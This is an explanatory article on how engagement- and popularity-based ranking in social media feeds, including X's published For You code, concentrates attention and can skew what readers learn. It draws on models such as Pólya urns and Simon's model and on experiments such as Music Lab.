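# How popularity-based ranking in social media feeds skews what people learn

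## What a feed shows, and why it is not a random sample

A feed is the ordered list of posts or news items that a platform shows a user. Facebook, TikTok, X and many news apps open on one. Meta, which owns Facebook, ranks posts there for more than 2 billion people, most of whom have more posts waiting than they could browse in one session. A recommender system therefore selects and orders items for each user. On the large platforms, it relies heavily on engagement, which is everything users do with a post that the platform can count: clicks, viewing time, comments and endorsements. An endorsement here means any like, share, repost or upvote.

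Most feeds are more likely to show posts that many people have already liked, shared or clicked, so the posts a reader sees don't mirror everything people have written on a question. Someone who reads thirty posts on a disputed question and finds twenty of them on one side will tend to lean that way, which would be sensible if the posts were a representative sample. Beliefs formed from such a feed can be wrong even when most of the available information is right.

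### How X builds a feed

X, formerly Twitter, offers the most detailed public view of a working feed system. In August 2026, the company released the code that affects whether a post appears in For You, its main algorithmic feed (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). It had published an overview of the system in May (X, 2026).

When a user opens For You, the system fetches their recent engagement and the list of accounts they follow, then gathers candidate posts, mainly from two sources. A store called Thunder supplies recent posts from followed accounts. A machine-learning model called Phoenix searches the rest of the platform. It represents the user's history and each post as lists of numbers, then retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked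 or muted accounts. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's AI-assisted walkthrough of the August code, a few thousand candidates go in, scoring keeps 50, and 35 reach the screen. The extra 15 replace posts that later checks remove.

The scoring works by prediction. For each candidate, Phoenix estimates how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, report it and so on. The May overview lists fifteen such actions and the August code has about sixty. The system multiplies each estimate by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

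*score = Σ weight × P(action)*

*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the release, lists X's main weights. The table applies five of them to two posts, and the predicted chances are invented.

| Action | Weight | Post A: chance | Post A: adds | Post B: chance | Post B: adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 20% | 0.100 |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 2% | 0.020 |
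| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 0.4% | 0.020 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.5% | 0.100 | 0.05% | 0.010 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 | 0.01% | −0.023 |
| Score | | | 0.197 | | 0.127 |

Post B ranks below Post A, even though this user is twice as likely to like Post B. Half of Post A's score comes from a one-in-two-hundred chance that the user will copy the link.

As Antipov explained, the weights multiply the predicted chances that one viewer will like or report a post, and reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so a report needs a very large weight to have a noticeable effect on the post's score. Soon after the release, some people misread the weights to mean that one report cancels 468 likes, since 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. X's developers added a note to the code the next day to correct this.

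Each predicted second of viewing time adds 0.004 to the same sum, so 125 predicted seconds count as much as a like predicted with certainty. The role of viewing time may soon change. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported in October that Musk, who owns X, had described new models to predict viewing time and to identify posts that users read to the end. X had not explained how much these would count relative to the existing signals.

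The system makes a few adjustments after computing the sum. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, with a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score. Another step holds back posts that resemble one another too closely. The system can also lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. Only this last adjustment works directly against popularity, and it affects one post in a feed of 35.

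Other platforms follow much the same steps. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* describes a pool of posts from friends, Pages and groups, which the system ranks by predicted value to the user. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* describes a lightweight model that cuts the pool to about 1,000 items, after which the system scores the top 200. TikTok predicts how likely a user is to like, share, comment on or skip a video, then combines these predictions into one score.

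### Popularity-based and engagement-based ranking

All of these are forms of engagement-based ranking, in which the platform orders posts by the predicted chance that a given user will engage with them. Popularity-based ranking is simpler. It orders posts by how much engagement they have already received, and every user gets the same order.

Most theoretical work on the subject models popularity-based ranking, or something close to it, because it is far easier to analyse. For example, *Learning from Viral Information* (Dasaratha and He, 2022) describes the feed with a single number, the virality weight λ. This is the probability that the platform fills a slot by choosing a post with probability proportional to its popularity. Otherwise, the platform picks a post uniformly at random. X's code contains nothing like this, and its scoring formula has no term for the number of likes a post already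 has.

Past popularity still affects the feed in at least three ways. First, Phoenix learned what to predict from records of what users had engaged with before. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, a comment from a German media research institute, argued in January 2026 that this training had taught the model to treat posts that draw many likes, replies or reposts as potentially interesting to others. The claim is an interpretation of the design, not a test result, but it fits how such models generally work. Second, Thunder stores the reposts of followed accounts along with their original posts, so each repost can make a post a candidate in more feeds. Third, other users' reactions affect what a reader sees, though according to comments in X's code they mainly affect what people with similar behaviour see. This personalization means that popularity among people like the reader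 counts most.

Meta says an Instagram post will appear higher in a person's feed if many people have interacted positively with it or with similar posts. In a study of an earlier version of X's system, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) similarly found that the median post had 933 likes in the algorithmic feed and 40 in the chronological one.

The simplification seems tolerable for some purposes, because a popularity model can roughly describe what users see on average. But it explains little about why two users see different things, and it cannot represent a post with six likes that ranks first in one person's feed because the system predicts that person will reply.

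### The chronological feed as a baseline

A chronological feed shows only posts from followed accounts, newest first. Researchers often compare algorithmic feeds with it. It has no ranking formula, but it is not neutral, because it still selects which posts people see.

A chronological feed favours people who post a lot. If a user follows ten accounts, and nine post once a day while the tenth posts twenty times, the tenth supplies 20 of the day's 29 posts, or 69%. X's penalty for repeated authors would reduce that share, but a chronological feed doesn't apply it.

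A chronological feed also reflects whom the user chose to follow. People follow friends, colleagues, celebrities and those they agree with, rather than a random set of accounts. Popularity still affects what they see, since a post by an account with a million followers enters a million chronological feeds and a post by an account with a hundred followers enters a hundred. Comparing an algorithmic feed with a chronological one therefore measures the difference between two ways of selecting posts, not how far either is from a random sample.

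### Random and selected samples

In a random sample, every post in the pool has the same chance of appearing, so a large enough sample closely resembles the pool. In a selected sample, some posts have a better chance than others, so even a very large sample may still differ from the pool.

Take a pool of 100 stories. Sixty are true and have 10 endorsements each; forty are false and have 30 each. If the platform fills a slot by a uniform draw, the story is true 60% of the time. Now let the platform draw in proportion to endorsements. The true stories hold 60 × 10 = 600 endorsements and the false ones 40 × 30 = 1,200, so the chance of a true story is 600 out of 1,800, or 33%. An even mix of the two rules, with λ at one half, gives the average of 60% and 33%, which is 47%. For any λ the chance is

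*P(true) = (1 − λ) × 60% + λ × 33.3%*

and it falls below one half once λ passes 0.375. Popularity doesn't have to govern the whole feed to turn a true majority in the pool into a false majority on the screen.

Reading more stories makes the problem worse. We can see this by calculating how often at least three out of five stories are true when a reader sees five, each drawn independently from the same pool.

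| Rule for filling a slot | Chance that one story is true | Chance that most of five are true |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw (λ = 0) | 60% | 68% |
| Even mix (λ = 0.5) | 47% | 44% |
| Popularity-weighted (λ = 1) | 33% | 21% |

If each feed showed fifty stories instead of five, the reader of the uniform feed would very probably see a true majority, while the reader of the popularity-weighted feed would very probably see a false one.

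The direction of the error depends on the example's assumption that false stories are three times as popular as true ones. If true stories had 30 endorsements each and false ones 10, the popularity-weighted draw would be true 82% of the time, compared with 60% for a random sample. A selected sample can be better than a random one if people endorse what is true more often than what is false.

A reader who knew that the platform chose stories in proportion to their endorsements, and who could see the counts, could correct for the selection by dividing each story's influence by its count. That would recover the 60–40 split. On a real platform this is close to impossible, because a post's chance of appearing depends on dozens of predictions that the reader never sees. Many people may not even try to correct for selection, a habit that researchers call selection neglect.

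### Information friction and two kinds of confirmation bias

Economists use the term information friction for anything that keeps people from learning what they could from the available information, such as a paywall or a lack of time. In the example, the pool leans towards the truth by 60 to 40, so anyone who read all of it and went with the majority would be right. A popularity-weighted feed is a friction because it makes that answer harder to reach.

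Confirmation bias is a person's tendency to seek, believe and pass on what fits their existing beliefs. A reader with a strong confirmation bias can reach wrong conclusions even from a random sample of stories, by skipping the ones that don't fit or explaining them away.

Social confirmation bias is a loop in which popular posts shape beliefs and those beliefs keep the same posts popular. It can occur even if every user reasons well. Suppose the hundred stories all bear on one yes-or-no question, with the true stories supporting the right answer and the false ones the wrong answer. A reader who cannot tell how the platform picked the stories, and has no reason to suspect that popularity favours the wrong side on this question, does best to accept the answer that most of the stories they see support. If 100 such readers each see five popularity-weighted stories and then endorse one that supports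 the answer they reached, about 21 endorse a true story and 79 a false one. The total for true stories rises from 600 to 621 and the total for false stories from 1,200 to 1,279. For the next hundred readers, the chance that a slot holds a true story is therefore 32.7%, down from 33.3%.

None of the people in this example clung to a belief, and they would be easy to help. If the same 100 people saw a uniform draw, about 68 would reach the right answer. Readers who discount whatever they dislike would gain much less from a better feed. The loop is also not automatic. Under the even mix, about 44 of the 100 endorse a true story, which is more than the one-third share of endorsements that true stories have now, so the gap begins to close. In practice, the feed's bias and readers' own bias can reinforce each other, since people who endorse only what they already believe add to the counts that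 steer everyone else's feed.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside an example, and there are four main views. One is that popularity ranking pools knowledge, because endorsements reflect what earlier readers worked out, which makes a popular post a better guide than a random one. Another is that the same ranking can make falsehoods self-sustaining, even among users who reason well. A third is that the problem comes from who endorses posts, since the most engaged users supply most of the signals and so have outsized influence over what everyone else sees. The fourth is that users' own choices about whom to follow and what to click matter more than the ranking does.

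## How early popularity compounds until a few posts reach most users

When a feed ranks posts by popularity, posts near the top get more clicks, some of the people who click also endorse them, and the endorsements keep those posts near the top. Researchers call this process cumulative advantage, or "rich get richer". It depends partly on position bias, the tendency to click items higher in a list regardless of what they say. Randall Munroe wrote on Reddit's company blog in 2009, in a passage quoted in *Learning from Viral Information*, that a few early upvotes move a comment to the top, where more people read it and vote on it.

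### Two equally good posts

The simplest model of cumulative advantage is the Pólya urn, which George Pólya used to describe the spread of disease. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever.

For a feed, replace the balls with endorsements. Two equally good posts, A and B, start with one endorsement each. Readers arrive one at a time, and each endorses one of the posts with a probability proportional to its current count. The first reader is equally likely to choose either. If they choose A, the count is 2–1 and the next reader chooses A with probability 2/3. After two readers there are three possible counts:

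- 3–1, with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3
- 2–2, with probability 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3
- 1–3, with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3

After 100 readers, A is equally likely to have gained any number of endorsements from 0 to 100. A's share eventually settles, and *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the standard result that the final share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. So there is a one-in-five chance that one of two identical posts ends up with at least 90% of the endorsements, and only a one-in-ten chance that both finish between 45% and 55%. If 10,000 readers had ignored the counts and tossed coins, each post would almost always have received between 48% and 52%.

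A's share settles because each endorsement moves it less than the one before. A first endorsement for A raises its share from 50% to 67% and gives it a three-in-four chance of finishing ahead. The thousandth endorsement moves the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Larger starting counts reduce the effect of luck. If both posts start with ten endorsements, A's final share falls between about 29% and 71% in 95% of cases.

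Someone who saw only the endorsements could not tell that luck had decided the outcome. If A's share settles at 80%, the sequence of endorsements has the same statistical properties as one from readers who never saw the counts and who each had an 80% chance of preferring A.

The urn model assumes that popularity decides everything. Suppose instead that the virality weight λ is below 1, so some of the feed's choices ignore popularity. If the feed shows each reader one of the two posts and the reader endorses it, A's share returns to one half in the long run. With λ at 0.5, the total number of readers must grow to about four times what it was to halve an early lead, on average. With λ at 0.9, it must grow to about a thousand times what it was, and most posts never reach that many readers.

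### A stream of new posts

On a real platform, new posts keep arriving. A model that the economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1955 covers this case. Every post gets one popularity point when it appears and another for each endorsement. Each new point goes to a new post with probability α. Otherwise, it goes to an existing post, with a probability proportional to the points that post already has.

As Dodds, Dewhurst and colleagues (2016), in *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage*, explain, the model leads to a power law: among posts with many points, the fraction that have exactly k points is proportional to k raised to a negative power. The exponent is

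*1 + 1/(1 − α)*

If a platform receives one new post for every three endorsements, one point in four starts a new post, so α is 1/4 and the exponent is about 2.33. Posts with at least 10,000 points are then about 1/22 as common as posts with at least 1,000, and posts with at least 100,000 are about 1/22 as common as posts with at least 10,000. The model of rational users in *Learning from Viral Information* also produces a power law.

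The exponent determines how much the top posts hold. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, a review of such distributions, gives a formula for the share of the total that belongs to the top fraction P. With Simon's exponent, it simplifies to

*share = P^α*

With α at 1/4, the top 20% of posts hold about 67% of all points, the top 1% hold 32% and the top 0.1% hold 18%. These figures are slightly too low because the formula treats points as a continuous quantity. When α is smaller, more points go to existing posts, so points are more concentrated. At α = 0.1, the top 1% hold 63%.

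When α is 1/4, about 57% of posts never receive an endorsement. Dodds and colleagues also found that the average wait for a new item's first additional point is infinite, while the average wait for the next one is finite. A post therefore gains a large advantage if its author's friends endorse it straight away.

The first item in the model does better still. It has no competitors until the second arrives, and it ends up 1/α times as large as the power law predicts, which is 4 times when α is 1/4 and 100 times when α is 0.01. Dodds and colleagues found something similar in citations of research on "scale-free networks". The paper that started the field had 9.8 times as many citations as the pattern among the other papers implied. The other papers' citations gave an α of about 0.11, for which the model predicts a factor of about nine.

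Arrival order predicts success much less well for later items. Dodds and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with α at 0.01. From about the tenth item on, the middle 95% of an item's final ranks spanned a factor of 100.

Posts in a feed also age, which the model ignores. *Social Contagion* (2012), a study of Twitter and the news-sharing site Digg, found that a story was unlikely to receive new votes after a day or two. Popularity looked roughly like a power law on Twitter, but on Digg it followed a lognormal distribution, which has fewer extreme values. One explanation for Digg's pattern is that stories compete for attention and lose their novelty. On such a platform, an early lead helps a story gain many more votes only during its first day or two.

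### How concentrated attention is

Recent measurements come mostly from video platforms and count views. *Shorter Is Different* (2024) measured the views videos received in their first seven days on Bilibili and Kuaishou, two Chinese platforms. *SILC* (2026) used data donated by TikTok users to study the play counts of 2.65 million videos. The table compares their results with Simon's model.

| | Top 0.01% | Top 0.1% | Top 20% |
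|---|---|---|---|
| Simon's model, α = 1/4 | 10% | 18% | 67% |
| TikTok | not reported | not reported | 80% |
| Bilibili | 6.8% | 28.9% | 97.7% |
| Kuaishou | 22.7% | 58.8% | 98.4% |

The TikTok figure probably understates concentration, because videos that hardly anyone watches are less likely to turn up in donated data. The Kuaishou figures leave out videos with no views.

The bottom 80% of videos on Bilibili and Kuaishou get about 2% of views, compared with 33% of points in the model. Part of the gap arises because a platform has many more views than endorsements for each new video, so the right α for views is much smaller than 1/4. But no single α fits, because a value low enough to match the bottom 80% on Bilibili would give the top 0.01% nearly nine-tenths of all views, and they actually get 6.8%. Attention on Bilibili is spread over many more hits than pure cumulative advantage would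 produce. Ageing and personalization are both plausible reasons, since they prevent one old favourite from filling everybody's feed.

High concentration also doesn't show that the loop caused it. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* describes several other processes that lead to power laws, including random typing on a typewriter. The top posts could also be much better than the rest. To separate quality from luck, researchers would need to run the same history several times.

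### Music Lab

The experimental evidence on cumulative advantage online largely starts with *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006). The researchers built a website called Music Lab where 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a site for teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

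A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the rest into eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, who also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who saw no counts. Since all eight worlds had the same songs and similar people, large differences between them had to come from early choices influencing later ones.

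The team ran the experiment twice. The first time, 7,149 participants saw the songs in a randomly ordered grid. The second time, 7,192 participants saw them in a single column, and in the eight worlds the most downloaded songs were at the top.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in every one of the eight worlds than among people who saw no download counts. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group without counts. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could have almost any result.

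The stronger effects in the second experiment may not be due to ranking alone, because other things changed too. The layout was different, and the proportion of women rose from 36% to 74% because the team had recruited from different parts of the site. The researchers doubted that this mattered much. More basically, a song's count and its position rose together in that experiment, so the results cannot show how much each contributed.

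Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets than in Music Lab, where participants took part only once and could not discuss the songs on the site, and where there was no marketing or press coverage. Because nobody can be wrong about which song they like, the experiment cannot show whether popularity leads people away from the truth.

A 2008 follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether false popularity can become real. The researchers inverted the songs' displayed popularity and let 12,207 people use the site. Most songs' false popularity became real over time, but this did not hold for the market as a whole.

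### Position and displayed counts

In *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026) separated the two signals that Music Lab had combined. In their experiment, 370 people in the United States chose one article to read on each of four topics (climate change, immigration, gender policies and vaccination), making 1,480 choices in total. For each topic they saw a scrollable list of ten articles about the same event, two from each of five political positions between far left and far right. They could see each article's headline and a left, centre or right label, but not the outlet's name.

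The researchers randomized the order of the articles for each participant and topic. In March 2026, 166 participants saw the lists without like or share counts. In September, another 204 saw randomly assigned like and share counts next to each article, so a high count contained no information about the article.

If position and like counts had no effect, each position and each like count would get about 10% of clicks. Top-ranked articles got 17.8% and bottom-ranked ones got 7.8%. Articles with the highest like counts got 21%, and those with the lowest got 7.2%.

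D'Ignazi and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that also included the political positions of readers and articles. In the model, moving an article from the bottom to the top of the list typically raised its chance of a click by 141% to 162%. Giving it the highest counts instead of the lowest raised that chance by 158% to 268%. The counts alone predicted clicks better than position or politics alone. Popular posts may therefore keep an advantage even on a platform that shuffles its feed, as long as it displays the counts.

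The size of the count effect may not carry over to real feeds, because the researchers used a wide range of counts, from a few likes to around a thousand, to make the differences obvious. The results also vary by topic, and position had no statistically significant effect for climate change. The experiment shows the effect of a high count compared with a low one, but not the effect of displaying counts at all, because the two groups took part six months apart and the researchers did not assign people to them at random.

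Participants also had to click something, and their clicks did not change what the next person saw. The experiment therefore measures how much position and counts influence a single choice, but not how far that influence compounds.

### When the smaller group gets more clicks

*The Few-get-richer* (Germano, Gómez and Le Mens, 2019) shows how cumulative advantage can also favour one side of an issue because that side has fewer posts. For example, 100 readers might choose among 20 news sources ranked by clicks. Forty click only left-leaning sources, forty click only right-leaning ones, and twenty click whatever is near the top.

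Suppose three of the sources lean left and seventeen lean right. The forty left-leaning readers give each left-leaning source about 13 clicks, while the forty right-leaning readers give each right-leaning source only two or three. The three left-leaning sources rise to the top and attract the other twenty readers, so the left gets 60 clicks and the right gets 40. If seventeen sources leaned left and three leaned right, the left would get 40 and the right 60. Readers' tastes are the same in both cases, but the side with fewer sources gets more traffic.

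Germano and colleagues proved a version of this result for a model in which each step up the list multiplies the chance of a click by a fixed factor. With 20 items and a factor of 1.22, the proof covers any comparison between a group of at most nine items and one of at least eleven. The proof assumes that most readers have no preference between the groups. In simulations without that assumption, the effect still appeared even when seven times as many readers preferred the larger group.

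They also tested it on 786 people, who each clicked one of 20 pictures of cats and dogs. The dog pictures started at the bottom of the list. For half the groups the order stayed fixed, and for the other half the most-clicked pictures moved to the top. The table gives the share of clicks that went to dog pictures.

| Dog pictures out of 20 | Fixed order | Ordered by clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 71% |
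| 8 | 40% | 76% |
| 12 | 37% | 69% |
| 17 | 44% | 53% |

Seventeen dog pictures drew more clicks than three when the order was fixed, but fewer when clicks determined the order. A difference in tastes does not explain this reversal, because about 55% of participants in both the three-picture and seventeen-picture groups called themselves dog people. The eight-picture group breaks the pattern, probably because it happened to include more dog people (65%).

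The evidence is still limited because each row with a changing order comes from a single run with about 100 people, and Music Lab showed how much such runs can differ by chance. However, Germano and colleagues reproduced the main pattern in simulations based on the preferences they estimated.

This result means that a platform that removes only some of the sources publishing false stories could increase total traffic to such stories. Readers of the removed sources may concentrate on the ones that remain and push them up the ranking, where other people will see them. No one has shown this happening on a real platform, and removing all such sources would avoid it. The readers who push a small group up the ranking may also hold extreme political views, in which case extreme posts would rise too.

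The 2024 election for governor of Tokyo may be an example of the few-get-richer effect. *YouTube Clips and Broad but Shallow Attention to Candidates* (2026) found that the 15,335 videos that mentioned Koike had about 440 million views, while the 6,685 that mentioned Ishimaru had about 990 million, or roughly five times as many per video. The study doesn't separate the few-get-richer effect from two other possible explanations: viewers may simply have found Ishimaru more interesting, and he benefited from short clips that other people cut and uploaded, which accounted for about 425 million of his views.

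### Which accounts gained on Twitter

A feed can also concentrate attention on a few accounts, even if no single post dominates. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from February 2023, shortly after Elon Musk bought Twitter, that includes the same users' engagement-based and chronological feeds at the same time. Most of the analysis covers 376 users in the United States, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning.

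The researchers measured centralization with a score that is 0 when every account reaches the same number of users and rises towards 1 as one account dominates. The score was 0.24 for the chronological feeds and 0.46 for the engagement-based ones. The engagement-based feeds also contained about half as many different accounts, 11,800 compared with 22,900.

Most of the increase in centralization came from Musk's account, which appeared in 94 of the 376 chronological feeds and 179 of the engagement-based ones. The second most visible account, the US president's, went from 74 feeds to 68. Several commentators and influencers appeared in more feeds, while news organizations appeared in fewer. The Associated Press appeared in 40 fewer and the New York Times in 33 fewer.

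Efstratiou and colleagues then looked for traits associated with gaining or losing visibility. Accounts that Musk had replied to or reposted gained the most, and accounts that posted more conflict-stirring content also gained. Verified business and government accounts lost visibility. Right-leaning accounts had gained overall, but that advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for these other traits, while left-leaning accounts still lost some visibility.

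The number of followers made no detectable difference, which does not fit easily with the simple explanation that the feed makes big accounts bigger. Musk's rise may also have had little to do with compounding. The code Twitter published the following month included a label for his posts, although the researchers think it was probably there for testing and monitoring. The study covers about two weeks and cannot separate the ranking's effect from that of the preferences the system had learned from its users.

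Recommendations based on other people's activity can even spread attention out. In 2012, Zhihu, a large Chinese question-and-answer site, stopped recommending topics similar to a user's existing interests and began recommending topics based on the activity of the user's followers and the people the user followed. According to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, where one of the researchers works, users' interests became less concentrated after the change, and popular topics gained significantly fewer subscribers than unpopular ones. Zhihu's system drew on each user's own contacts, and a topic that is popular among one user's contacts may be little known among another's.

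## The view that ranking by popularity helps people learn

Nobody can read everything written on a question, so readers need some way to choose. People who have read and endorsed a post have already judged it, and a feed that ranks posts by endorsements lets everyone else benefit from their judgment. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2018) describes a widely shared expectation that good items will "bubble up" in this way, which is why platforms routinely highlight what is popular.

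Popularity ranking can help even if the endorsers aren't experts. In the earlier pool of 60 true and 40 false stories, choosing stories in proportion to their endorsements is more likely to pick a true one than choosing uniformly at random if the average true story has more endorsements than the average false one. Counting many people's endorsements can also turn each person's slight advantage in telling true stories from false ones into a large advantage for the group.

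### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the standard argument for this view in 1785. It applies when the members of a group judge a yes-or-no question independently and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

Take two posts that give opposite answers to a question. Each of 101 people reads both and endorses the one they believe, and each has a 55% chance of being right. The correct post wins if it gets at least 51 endorsements, which happens with probability

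*Σ C(101, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(101 − k), for k from 51 to 101, ≈ 84%*

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 101. With 11 people the majority is right 63% of the time, and with 1,001 it is right 99.9% of the time. Someone who believes the more popular of the two posts will therefore do much better than someone who reads both and decides alone. By the same theorem, if each person has only a 45% chance of being right, the majority of 101 is right 16% of the time.

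A ranked feed breaks the assumption that readers judge independently. Later readers see the posts that earlier readers endorsed, usually near the top and with the count displayed, and both the position and the count attract clicks. Even readers who ignore the counts may make the same mistake because the feed shows them all the same few posts.

The damage depends on how people influence one another. The table gives the approximate chance that the correct post wins under three rules. Under the second, each reader after the first has a 50% chance of copying an earlier reader picked at random. Under the third, each later reader has a 20% chance of copying the first one. Readers who don't copy are right 55% of the time.

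| How readers decide | 101 readers | 1,001 readers |
|---|---|---|
| All independently | 84% | 99.9% |
| Half copy a random earlier reader | 67% | 88% |
| A fifth copy the first reader | 59% | 55% |

Under the second rule, 101 readers are about as reliable as 19 independent ones, and larger crowds are still more reliable than smaller ones. Under the third, a large crowd is no more reliable than its first member. If that person is wrong, each later reader has only a 44% chance of being right, so adding readers makes a wrong majority more likely. Popularity ranking can therefore pool knowledge if enough people keep judging for themselves and no early endorsement has too much influence.

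### How much popularity is useful

Ciampaglia and colleagues built a model to find out how much people should rely on popularity when some of their choices still depend on quality. The model has 1,000 items, which could be songs, videos or news articles, each with a fixed quality between 0 and 1. All items start equally popular, and people then choose one at a time.

Some choices depend on quality alone, so people are twice as likely to pick an item of quality 0.8 as one of quality 0.4. The other choices depend on popularity alone. The chance of picking an item is then proportional to

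*1 / rank^c*

where the most popular item has rank 1. The exponent c is the exploration cost, which represents how much effort it takes to look beyond the top of the list. At c = 0, people who follow popularity are equally likely to pick any item. As c rises, they concentrate on the top few.

The researchers varied the exploration cost and the share of choices that followed popularity, and ran 100 simulations of 100 million choices for each combination. In the table below, the middle columns are calculated from the formula, and the last column shows the simulation results.

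| Exploration cost (c) | Popularity-based choices that go to the top item | To the top ten | Share of popularity-based choices that gives the best average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1% | 0% |
| 1 | 13% | 39% | about 30% |
| 3 | 83% | 99.6% | 0% |

When the exploration cost is below 1, choosing by popularity only lowers the average quality of what people choose. Popularity-based choices are then spread so widely over the list that they barely favour the best items, and each one replaces a choice based on quality. When the cost is high, an item that gets ahead early by luck receives most of the popularity-based choices, and the ranking settles before better items can catch up.

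When the cost is around 1, popularity-based choices favour the top items enough to be useful but leave time for choices based on quality to correct the order. If more than about 30% of choices follow popularity, however, early luck starts to affect the ranking too much.

The benefit is modest even at the best setting. With no popularity-based choices, the average quality is 0.67. The formula gives an average of about 0.73 if 30% of choices follow a ranking perfectly ordered by quality. Popularity also makes the ranking slightly less accurate, because some poor items rise above better ones. If all choices follow popularity, the average falls to 0.5, the same as picking at random.

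Ranking by popularity helps only within a narrow range, whose limits depend on how long the process runs. In an earlier version of the paper, Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017) used a hundredth as many choices per simulation and found that the best share was about 40%, and that some reliance on popularity also helped at high exploration costs. The length of the process matters for news because most posts lose readers' interest long before a ranking settles. Dasaratha and He proved a related result, that a moderate virality weight improves the accuracy of rational users.

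Ciampaglia and colleagues suggest that platforms could estimate the exploration cost from how engagement falls with position, then adjust the ranking accordingly. A rough estimate from the experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues, based on the fall in clicks from first place to tenth, puts the cost at about 0.36, below the helpful range. The cost is probably higher in a real feed, because it is far longer than ten articles and people stop scrolling.

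A more serious limitation is that quality in the model means the chance that people pick an item when they cannot see its popularity. A false story that is more tempting than a true one therefore counts as better. The model's results apply to truth only where people tend to choose true posts without seeing how popular they are.

### When ranked search results lead to the right answer

Germano and Sobbrio (2017), in *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and Other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)*, model people using a search engine to answer a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, such as whether a vaccine is safe. Each website gives one answer. Each user starts with two hunches, one about the right answer and one about which answer most websites give.

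A user whose hunches agree clicks only on websites that give that answer. A user whose hunches conflict wants both to confirm their own view and to read what the majority says, and a website's position in the ranking can decide which they choose. Each click raises the website's position for later users. Germano and Sobbrio compare the long-run share of clicks on correct websites under this ranking with the share under a random order.

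In the first case, the hunch about the majority is the better guide to the truth and is usually right. Popularity ranking then does better than a random order if users care little about confirming their own view. If they care more, it can still do better, but only if the websites are not too accurate.

The last condition sounds backwards, and an example helps to explain it. Suppose there are 20 websites, most of them correct, and everyone knows which answer the majority gives. Users' own hunches are right 55% of the time, so the other 45% are torn, and they give their own view one-third of the weight and the majority two-thirds. If there is one false website and *s* is its weight in the ranking, a torn user clicks on it with probability

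*(s × 1/3) / (s × 1/3 + (1 − s) × 2/3 × 1/19)*

The 19 appears because the correct websites split the weight on the majority view between them. In a random order *s* is 1/20, so a torn user clicks on the false website one time in three, and it gets 15% of all clicks. Under popularity ranking, *s* changes until it equals the website's share of clicks, which happens at 39%. The same calculation for other numbers of false websites gives these results:

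| False websites out of 20 | Clicks on false websites, random order | Clicks on false websites, popularity ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 39% |
| 2 | 15% | 29% |
| 3 | 15% | 15% |
| 4 to 9 | 15% | close to 0% |

Popularity ranking almost eliminates traffic to false websites when there are several of them, because they divide their readers and fall in the ranking, but it more than doubles that traffic when there is only one. This is the few-get-richer effect again. Ranking by popularity therefore helps when each of the 20 websites has a 70% chance of being correct, since about six will typically be false, but hurts when each has a 95% chance, since typically only one will be false.

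Popularity ranking can also amplify a majority that is wrong. If only eight of the 20 websites were correct, those eight would get 18% of clicks when listed in random order and almost none when ranked by popularity.

In the opposite case, where users' own hunches are more reliable, popularity ranking does better if those hunches are accurate enough and users weight them heavily, again provided the websites are not too accurate. In both cases, it works when users mostly follow the more reliable of their two hunches.

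Germano and Sobbrio assume that users infer nothing from the ranking itself. They expect that more sophisticated users, who could observe how the ranking changed over time, would probably always learn the truth. They also find that personalization often makes learning worse on questions with one right answer, because it limits how much users learn from one another's clicks. It can help on questions where tastes differ, such as where to have dinner. The large platforms personalize their feeds heavily, so the model supports their rankings less than it supports a simple popularity ranking.

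### Endorsements and reading across party lines

Endorsements might also help people learn by drawing them to news they would otherwise avoid. People tend to pick sources that share their politics, a habit called selective exposure. *Selective Exposure in the Age of Social Media* (Messing and Westwood, 2012) tested whether endorsements weaken this habit.

In their first experiment, 739 people in the United States chose one of four articles in each of four news categories. Some saw each headline with only its source (Fox News, MSNBC, USA Today or Reuters), some with only a number of Facebook recommendations, and others with both. The researchers assigned the sources and numbers at random, giving one article in each set more than 10,000 recommendations and the rest at most 1,000.

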